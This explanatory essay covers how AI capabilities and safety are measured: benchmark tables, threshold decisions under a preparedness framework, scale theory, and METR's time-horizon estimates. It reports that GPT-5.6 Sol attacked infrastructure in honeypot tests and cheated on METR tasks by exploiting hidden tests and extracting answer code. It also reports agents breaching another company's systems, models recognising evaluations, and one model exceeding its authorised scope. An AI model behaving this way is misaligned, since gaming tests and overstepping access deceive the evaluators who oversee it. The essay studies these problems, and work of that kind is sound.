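# Whether AI Capabilities and Safety Can Be Measured and Predicted

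## From a test score to a claim about an AI system

An AI evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system tasks or puts it in situations and scores what it does. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Most of the systems evaluated are large language models. Developers train these programs to predict text, using a very large amount of it, and then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate computers. Developers evaluate the models during training and before release, and buyers, investors and regulators also use the scores. Decisions about deployment therefore depend on measurements of things like reasoning, planning and safety. Truong and Koyejo complain in *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 Stanford textbook, that people rarely examine how good those measurements are.

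### The table of responses

Every evaluation produces a table of results, which *Data*, the second chapter of the Stanford book, defines as a response matrix. Each row is a system, each column is an item (a question, task or scenario), and the entry $Y_{ij}$ records how system $i$ did on item $j$. The entry is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it can also be a fraction for partial credit, or blank if nobody ran that system on that item.

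Real tables vary a great deal in shape. The one for MMLU-Pro, an exam in 14 subjects, has 48 systems and 12,257 questions. For SWE-bench Verified, where the system has to resolve real issues from public software projects, it is 134 systems by 500 issues, and for the hacking exercises of CyBench only 8 by 40. The published score is normally the average of a row:

$$\bar{Y}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} Y_{ij}$$

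where $M$ is the number of items. One extra success moves a CyBench score by 2.5 percentage points and a SWE-bench Verified score by 0.2.

An invented example with four items shows what the average leaves out.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| System B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| System C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

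Systems A and B have the same score but did not succeed on any of the same items. If the first two items were algebra and the last two geometry, a buyer who needed geometry would want B, but the averages would not help them choose. This is why Truong and Koyejo call average accuracy largely uninformative about why a system succeeds or where it fails.

Some easily missed choices come before the averaging. In tests with many steps, each row in the table of scores is a model together with its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during the test, so the score depends partly on the harness. Scores also depend on the wording of the task. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has two prompt formats, and the same model gets different scores on the same problems in each. Some tables also have gaps. In the data that *Data* gives for LiveCodeBench, another programming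 benchmark, only 88.8% of the cells have entries because older models were tested on an earlier, shorter list of problems, so their averages cover a different set of questions from those of newer models.

### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, while a safety evaluation, as the term is used here, tests what it tends to do when it has the chance to cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, contains a clear example of each.

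The capability example is ExploitBench. Each item starts from a known security flaw in a piece of software, and the model has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Astra scored 100%.

The safety example follows an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built "honeypots" around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. These were simulated settings in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber safeguards and warns that the figures do not describe normal production use.

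Results from both evaluations appear in the same kind of table, but they don't support equally strong claims. One success on ExploitBench is enough to show that the system can do that task, while clean honeypot runs, however many there are, show only that the system left the bait alone in those situations. The same limit applies to benchmarks made of harmful requests, where the correct response is often a refusal. As *Data* points out, a model with a perfect score today may fail tomorrow against a new attack.

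The label "safety benchmark" does not show what kind of test a benchmark is. WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, is usually classed as a safety benchmark, but it tests hazardous knowledge. Both WMDP and ExploitBench are capability evaluations that people run for safety reasons.

### Four claims that rest on one score

People ask a score like Astra's 100% to support four claims, each of which goes further than the one before it:

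1. The system did this, on these items and under these conditions.
2. It has an ability (or a tendency) of which the result is a sign.
3. It will do the same elsewhere, on tasks and in settings that nobody tested.
4. So its developer may release it, perhaps with restrictions.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the general rule that the wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence has to be. For example, a tester can directly measure accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, but a claim about "mathematical reasoning" needs more evidence than the accuracy figure because such reasoning can't be measured directly.

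Astra solved every item on ExploitBench, and there is little to dispute about that result beyond the test conditions. It is less certain that Astra has the ability the score suggests, because ExploitBench uses published flaws and Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI had the same worry and assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with much less output. It also found and used two flaws that were new to V8's maintainers, which is the strongest evidence of ability because memory of published solutions cannot explain it. A separate question is whether the items measure "exploit development" or something else. This is a question of construct validity, which *Establishing Construct Validity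 in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes as the problem of linking theoretical capabilities to their empirical measurements.

The next step is a claim about other settings. OpenAI's internal rules reserve their highest level, Critical, for a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in *many* well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A perfect score on known flaws establishes neither ability. So OpenAI added assessments led by human experts, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. That is impressive evidence, but it covers only two targets, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts steered.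 Going from two systems to "many" is probably a good inference, but it is not a measured result.

The claim about release needs different evidence, because a high capability score counts against release. OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on safeguards, and its evidence for the safeguards was more test scores. One was the honeypot result. Another was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of these scores requires the same inferences, from the recorded results to a tendency and from that tendency to other settings, such as real attacks, where people write their own jailbreaks.

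### A release decision that depends on the chain

The rules behind this decision come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

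People make judgments at every step of the procedure, and no formula turns scores into a decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The 2025 text did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked that out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on the day Astra was released, describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

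Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is "measurable", meaning that someone can build evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The framework assumes that such evaluations exist.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version of the rules was on the way. The High and Critical levels have stayed in use meanwhile, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still has separate chapters for the evaluations that bear on each. Test results do affect OpenAI's decisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back an intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes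 how outside testing made a difference for GPT-6.2. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, a biosecurity test. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the early result exposed a weakness in only one layer of protection. SecureBio had 22 days between first access and public release.

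### Three demands from classical science

When people ask whether such scores are "real" measurements, they are usually comparing them to measurements in physics or chemistry. That standard has three requirements, and a measure can meet one without meeting the others.

The first is that attributes should be quantities with units. When two rods are laid end to end, their joint length is the sum of their lengths, which is why we can say that one rod is twice as long as another. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) observes that the theoretical basis for combining or even ordering attributes such as capability, robustness and alignment can be tenuous. A model that scores 80% on a test has solved twice as many items as one that scores 40%, but this doesn't establish that it is twice as capable.

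Measurements should also predict cases that nobody has observed. An engineer who knows the weight of a lorry and the strength of a bridge can tell whether the bridge will hold before the lorry crosses. Deciding whether to release an AI system requires the same kind of prediction from an evaluation, since the users, attackers and tasks that matter all come later.

Finally, results should accumulate. A boiling point measured in one laboratory is still useful in another decades later. Perrier describes AI evaluation as "a sort of wild-west" in which groups use their own unvalidated metrics and cannot compare their findings. Developers also keep retraining their systems, a problem chemists do not face, so a second measurement may differ from the first because the system has changed.

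A recent proposal shows how the demands come apart. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, asks AI developers to adopt a common yardstick. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his yardstick, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

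where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI takes the idea seriously enough to want industry-wide limits based on it: in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity is better defined than most benchmark scores because it has an exact definition that does not depend on anyone's idea of intelligence, though whether it measures intelligence is a separate question. Its record on prediction is mixed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and that below 0.8 OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. But Pachocki concedes that nobody could easily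 have foreseen those abilities at those values, and he does not know what the next drop will bring. Perplexity is weakest on accumulation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's.

### Why a readable network is still opaque

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and simple instructions for multiplying and adding them. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Anyone who has the model's file can read every number and rerun every step of the calculation that produced an answer.

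Language models are opaque in the sense that people can inspect their parameters but cannot yet explain their behaviour from them. In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the line of code that rejects a wrong password, because a programmer wrote it. A language model's parameters come from training, which starts with arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. If the trained model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal results from an enormous number of small multiplications, and nothing marks which ones were responsible or shows what they would do if the request were worded differently. Pachocki describes this kind of training as "less interpretable" than designing something from scratch.

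An engineer can calculate how a bridge will respond to an untried load from its geometry and the properties of its steel. AI systems are opaque, so an evaluator mostly has to judge them by their behaviour.

### The parties to the dispute

One group of researchers wants to build a measurement science of AI, starting from the sciences of testing people. Truong and Koyejo treat evaluation as inference. They use the table of responses as data to estimate latent properties, such as an ability, along with the error in the estimate. Their main tools come from psychometrics, the field that produced the statistics of educational and psychological tests. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, also in this group, argued in 2023 with Xiting Wang and other colleagues for using psychometrics to evaluate general-purpose AI, starting from the construct (the attribute a test is meant to measure) and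 then developing the test items.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that problems with measurement begin before any statistical analysis. Social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring contested concepts such as democracy and ideology, and they distinguish four levels. For "demeaning text", the background concept is everything people might mean by the phrase. The systematized concept is one explicit version, such as a list of linguistic patterns that compare a social group to animals, objects or diseases. The instrument might be a classifier that detects those patterns, and the measurements are the labels it assigns to particular outputs. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Paid annotators for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs,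 two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, received only a high-level definition, so they had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of what a stereotype is.

These two groups have a lot in common. Wallach and colleagues cite the paper by Wang, Hernández-Orallo and others with approval, and both warn against giving AI systems tests designed for humans without adapting them. They differ mostly in emphasis. The Stanford group focuses on estimation and the design of better tests. Wallach and colleagues put the argument over meaning first, and want policymakers, users and the people whom a system might demean to take part in it. They also caution that better measurements will not inevitably lead to better policy.

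The doubters, a looser group, accept that behavioural tests measure something but doubt that the results can support a claim of safety. Part of their case appears in the Stanford book itself. *Design*, its eleventh chapter, points out that careful training may cause a model both to pass a safety benchmark and to be safe, but that a developer who finds a shortcut can pass the benchmark without making the model safe. Pachocki, whose own company relies on such tests when it releases models, expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models become more aware of when they are being evaluated. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like its predecessor on most alignment evaluations and showed more signs of recognising tests. He reads the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because he expects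 evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

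## Whether a capability is a quantity

People on all sides of this dispute use test scores to claim that a new model is twice as good as the last one, that progress has sped up since 2024, or that it is levelling off. These claims treat capability as a quantity, an attribute that comes in amounts, as length and mass do. But a test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this is roughly true of all current measures of AI.

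### What different scales allow people to say

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how freely someone can change the numbers without losing what they record.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Strongest statement it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Numbers on football shirts | A and B are different |
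| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Finishing places in a race | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | The gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, kelvins | A is twice B |

Converting 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86. The two gaps are still equal, so "it warmed at a steady rate" is true on both scales. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale.

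Claims about AI progress usually require at least an interval scale, on which equal gaps represent equal differences in ability. "Model B is ahead of model A" requires only a ranking, but "progress is accelerating" requires comparing the sizes of gaps, and "ten times as capable" also requires a true zero. A benchmark score may be only an ordinal measure of ability, because going from 90% to 95% could take a far bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%, or a smaller one.

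### Conditions for an amount

The representational theory of measurement makes Stevens's classification testable. Perrier wants to use it as one foundation of a measurement theory for AI. In this theory, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. If the relation is "at least as capable as", the more capable system must always get the larger number.

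Even putting systems in order requires a relation that is transitive and that holds one way or the other between any two systems. In the four-item table in the previous section, System C solved everything that System A solved and one item more, so C is ahead of A however the items are weighted. But B solved an item that C missed, and nobody can rank B against C without first deciding how much each item counts. An average counts all items equally, which is the tester's decision and not a finding about the systems.

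Being able to rank models by capability is not enough to show that capability is an amount. Lengths can be added by laying rods end to end, but evaluators have no corresponding operation for models, and two mediocre programmers do not add up to a brilliant one. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for years over whether psychologists could measure anything without such an operation.

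The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found another route in 1964. Their additive conjoint measurement needs an outcome that depends on two things at once, such as a success rate that depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it uses only the order of the outcomes. One condition is independence: a model that is ahead on one kind of task must be ahead on all of them, and a kind of task that is harder for one model must be harder for every model. Another condition, double cancellation, is stricter. These invented success rates show how it can fail:

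| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| Middling model | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Strong model | 50% | 65% | 90% |

The order is consistent in every row and column. But the weak model does better on medium tasks (35%) than the middling model does on hard ones (30%), so easing the task from hard to medium more than makes up for the difference in ability between them. The middling model also does better on easy tasks (70%) than the strong model does on medium ones (65%), so easing the task from medium to easy more than makes up for the difference between those two. If abilities and difficulties are amounts that add, easing the task from hard to easy should more than make up for the difference between the weak and strong models, and the weak model should do better on easy tasks than the strong model does on hard ones. It does worse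 (45% against 50%), so no assignment of numbers to the models and tasks can reproduce the order in this table by addition.

If a table passes all such tests, and its abilities and difficulties are graded finely enough, the numbers for ability form an interval scale. Success rates also vary by chance, so an evaluator would have to run each model many times before treating a small reversal like this one as a real failure.

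The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists mostly built instruments without first testing whether the attributes they wanted to measure were quantitative, a hypothesis that could be false. He thinks Stevens made this easier by defining measurement as giving numerals to things by a rule, which is so broad that almost any scoring procedure qualifies. Michell does not deny that intelligence is a quantity, but he argues that sensible rankings and useful correlations cannot establish that it is one, because an attribute that can be ordered but is not quantitative would produce them too. AI researchers have borrowed their statistical models from psychometrics, so the same objection applies to them.

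### How thermometry got out of its circle

Temperature is the encouraging precedent. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid. To check that mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature, investigators had to know the temperatures, which required a thermometer that had already been checked. The problem was practical as well as logical, because mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between.

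Investigators escaped this circularity gradually. They began with instruments that showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, and trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Then they looked for fixed points, but even the boiling point of water varied with air pressure and the vessel. In 1777 a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish recommended using the temperature of the steam instead of the water.

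In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on any theory of heat. He required only that instruments of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule experimented on gases to estimate how far the air thermometer departed from the new scale, and used the results to correct the instrument they had started from. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

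Lewis takes some hope from the same history but sees worse obstacles for AI. Ordinary thermometric liquids expand nearly in proportion to one another, so early thermometers roughly agreed on a scale despite their differences. Popular measures of AI progress show trends with different basic shapes, one close to a straight line and another an exponential curve. AI also has very few fixed reference points comparable to the boiling point of water.

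### The Rasch model and the choice of scale

Most attempts to put AI systems on a scale use item response theory, a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. The simplest is the one that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta - b))}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of success, $\theta$ the ability of the system and $b$ the difficulty of the item. When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. The model's great appeal is that a comparison between two systems therefore comes out the same whichever items the tester uses.

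Suppose a developer releases three systems a year apart, with abilities 0, 1 and 2, and tests each on an item of difficulty 0.

| System | Success rate | Ability $\theta$ | Ability on the scale $u = e^{\theta}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| Year 3 | 88% | 2 | 7.4 |

In the third column progress is steady, at one unit a year. In the last column the system gains 1.7 units in the first year and 4.7 in the next, so progress is accelerating. The two columns fit the data equally well. If the difficulty of an item on the new scale is $d = e^{b}$, the Rasch model becomes

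$$P = \frac{u}{u+d}$$

which gives the same probability as before for every system and every item. No amount of further testing could favour one column over the other. Both have a sensible meaning, since $u$ tracks the odds of success and $\theta$ tracks their logarithm. An evaluator with these results can say that the odds of success rose 2.7-fold each year. Whether "ability" rose steadily or faster and faster depends on which column the evaluator decides to call ability.

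Data that fit the Rasch model also satisfy the conditions of additive conjoint measurement, and the model's supporters reply that this makes the $\theta$ column special. But those conditions concern only the order of the success rates, so $u$ satisfies them just as well if multiplication replaces addition. Michell has also pointed out that, oddly, cleaner data would yield less of a measurement. If systems responded without any randomness, each would pass every item below its ability and fail every item above it, and the results would contain only an order, because the spacing between abilities comes entirely from chance in the responses.

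Real test items also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model allows for this with a slope $a$ for each item:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute scores AI models, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the institute's scale. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 has expected scores of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 has expected scores of 59% and 72%.

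The slope improves the fit, but the same gain in ability no longer multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Ten points of ability multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. The order of difficulty also depends on the model, since ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. This violates the independence condition, so two-parameter data with crossing curves cannot pass the additive conjoint test.

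### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models score near zero on it and the best models score near the top a year or two later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting the two-parameter model to scores from 179 AI models. It treats each benchmark as a single item and uses a model's average score on it in place of a pass or fail. The data contain 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be linked through a chain of other models that share tests with them.

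Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula leaves the zero and the unit open, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which scored 2.65 in the original paper, at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, absolute values are meaningless but the scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This amounts to claiming that the ECI is an interval scale, but nobody has an independent measure of impressiveness to check the claim against.

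The claim matters because people draw conclusions from the index. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the best score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The statistical evidence for this is fair but not overwhelming. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. In resampled data, two lines scored better than one about 90% of the time on one standard criterion and 80% on another that penalises extra parameters more heavily. Ho and colleagues had found a similar break with an earlier version of the method, but when they ran that version on simulated data with no acceleration, it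 falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Even if the break is real when progress is measured in ECI points, some changes of scale would remove it. If each point above the April 2024 level counts for 0.54 of a point below it, progress follows a straight line. The order of the models stays the same, and so does every predicted score if the benchmark curves are redrawn to match. Raising $e$ to the power of the index instead turns the steady climb before 2024 into an acceleration too, leaving no steady period to contrast with the recent one.

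Epoch AI can reasonably defend the spacing of its ECI scale. On that scale, all the benchmarks share one S-shaped curve, which the model only shifts and stretches. On the rescaled version, the curves of benchmarks near the 2024 level would have odd kinks. If it were established that benchmarks share one S-curve, that would show which spacing is right.

The evidence for the shared curve is thin. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two versions fitted about equally well, each accounting for about 86 or 87% of the variation in scores. Yet a rise from 50% to 73% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88% on the S-curve, and about one and a half times as large on the straight line. Lewis concedes that swapping one sensible curve for another mostly affects fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring versions of a model,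 and leaves the broad pattern unchanged. A near-doubling of the rate would probably still appear after such a swap, but the more drastic rescalings above could remove it.

Regnault's modest test, whether instruments of the same type agree, gives a more encouraging result. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times after dropping random sets of benchmarks, and the estimates of the yearly rise mostly agreed. Their median was 0.54 in the original units, close to the 0.55 from the full set, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64.

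Measures of different types agree less well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index from WeirdML, and the time horizon that the nonprofit METR calculates from the length of the tasks models can complete. Three showed clear acceleration at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but WeirdML showed none. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It also notes that the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models intensively.

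Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration may come partly from a change in the benchmarks. New benchmarks multiplied in 2024, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By his calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If the benchmarks shifted toward these skills when the models did, part of that shift would appear as extra capability in the fitted model, and the agreement between the ECI and METR's measure could reflect a distortion that both share. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and the WeirdML result is consistent with both explanations. The safest conclusion is only that scores on mathematics and programming tests with checkable answers began to rise faster in about 2024.

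### METR's time horizon and the unit of minutes

METR's measure seems to escape the problem of arbitrary units, because it comes in minutes and hours. METR has people with relevant skills carry out a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(\log h - \log t))}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $\beta$ is the slope, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

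The formula has the same form as the ones above, with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, which is an improvement on the ECI, where the only evidence of a benchmark's difficulty is how AI models did on it.

An eight-hour task takes twice as long as a four-hour task, so it is meaningful to say that a model's horizon has doubled, even without a theory of intelligence. It does not follow that the model is twice as capable. Lewis illustrates this with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, whose horizons were 293 minutes for version 4.5 and 719 minutes for version 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

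A task's length in minutes also depends on whose completion times are measured. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's codebase. If experts were ten times faster on every task, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the ratios between models would stay the same, but if their advantage varied with task length, the ratios would change too. He adds that in studies of human test-takers, differences in ability tend to multiply or divide completion times. If so, steady improvement in ability would produce exponential growth in task length, and the exponential trend in horizons would reflect a general fact about how people complete tasks.

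The comparison with the ECI is the worked example of the previous section in real life. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons, the scores tracked the *logarithm* of the horizon closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.85. Their conversion formula is $h = \exp(3.69C - 4.58)$, with $C$ the capability score and $h$ in minutes. Applying it to three of their scores gives:

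| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

In capability units, the step from GPT-4 to o1 was nearly twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 (0.68 against 0.37). In minutes, it was less than a third as large (42 against 135). Which step was the bigger advance therefore depends on the scale, even though both scales rank the models in almost the same order. The choice of scale also affects the acceleration result. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizon before looking for a change of pace, so the speed-up it reports there is a faster rate of exponential growth. Measured in hours, the horizon was already accelerating before that change.

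### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The horizon is also hard to measure for the strongest models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. To estimate a horizon of several days, METR therefore has to extend the fitted curve past its data.

A hypothetical example shows how fragile that is. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, the curve reaches 50% at about 40 hours, but if the slope is 0.3, it does so at nearly 200 hours. The success rate on eight-hour tasks is the same in both cases. The fivefold difference comes from the slope, which depends heavily on how the model did on the easier tasks.

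With GPT-5.6 Sol a second difficulty made this worse. METR (2026) found more cheating in its runs than it had detected in any public model tested with the same harness. By cheating METR means that the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

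| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Each rule has a weakness. Counting a cheating run as a failure may hide the fact that the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for stealing an answer, which is a different skill from writing the software. Discarding the runs would be neutral only if cheating were equally likely on every task, and it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, shows how few tasks constrain that end of the curve.

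GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model with a wide interval. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. But the top of that range was less than five times the bottom, and the model was well within the range of the task suite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the usual scoring rule gives an interval with an eightfold spread, and the choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, or between four and five doublings. Epoch AI's *FAQ* roughly equated 5 points on its index with one doubling at the time of the index's launch. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equivalent to about 23 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

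METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the figures could still vary even if everyone agreed on the rule.

### What an ordinal or conventional scale is good for

A practical evaluator could accept all of this and carry on, because most decisions that depend on test scores require only that models be ranked. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are thresholds, and the company has to judge which side of a threshold a model is on. Lewis's argument doesn't affect judgments of this kind, such as the one METR reached on GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable horizon. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and so did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI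 self-improvement.

Some claims about time also depend only on the order of the scores. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024 with an ECI of 142.3. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its acceleration analysis, the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to score higher is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from July 2025. That seven-month lag is the same on any scale that preserves the order, though uncertainty in the two scores makes the lag uncertain too.

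Conventional scales can also be useful for prediction. Physicists found thermometers useful long before Thomson explained what the degrees meant. The capability score of Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon better ($R^2$ of 0.85) than GPQA Diamond, a well-known test of science questions, did alone (0.75). Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median was 0.62. The score therefore carries information that most single benchmarks lack, even though it rests on a convention about curves. Forecasters who extend a trend have to choose a scale on which the trend looks simple, and they can judge that choice by how well it predicts later results. Epoch AI compared its candidate trends this way, and the AI Futures Project used METR's horizon to model when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

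I think this reply succeeds for thresholds, rankings and lags.

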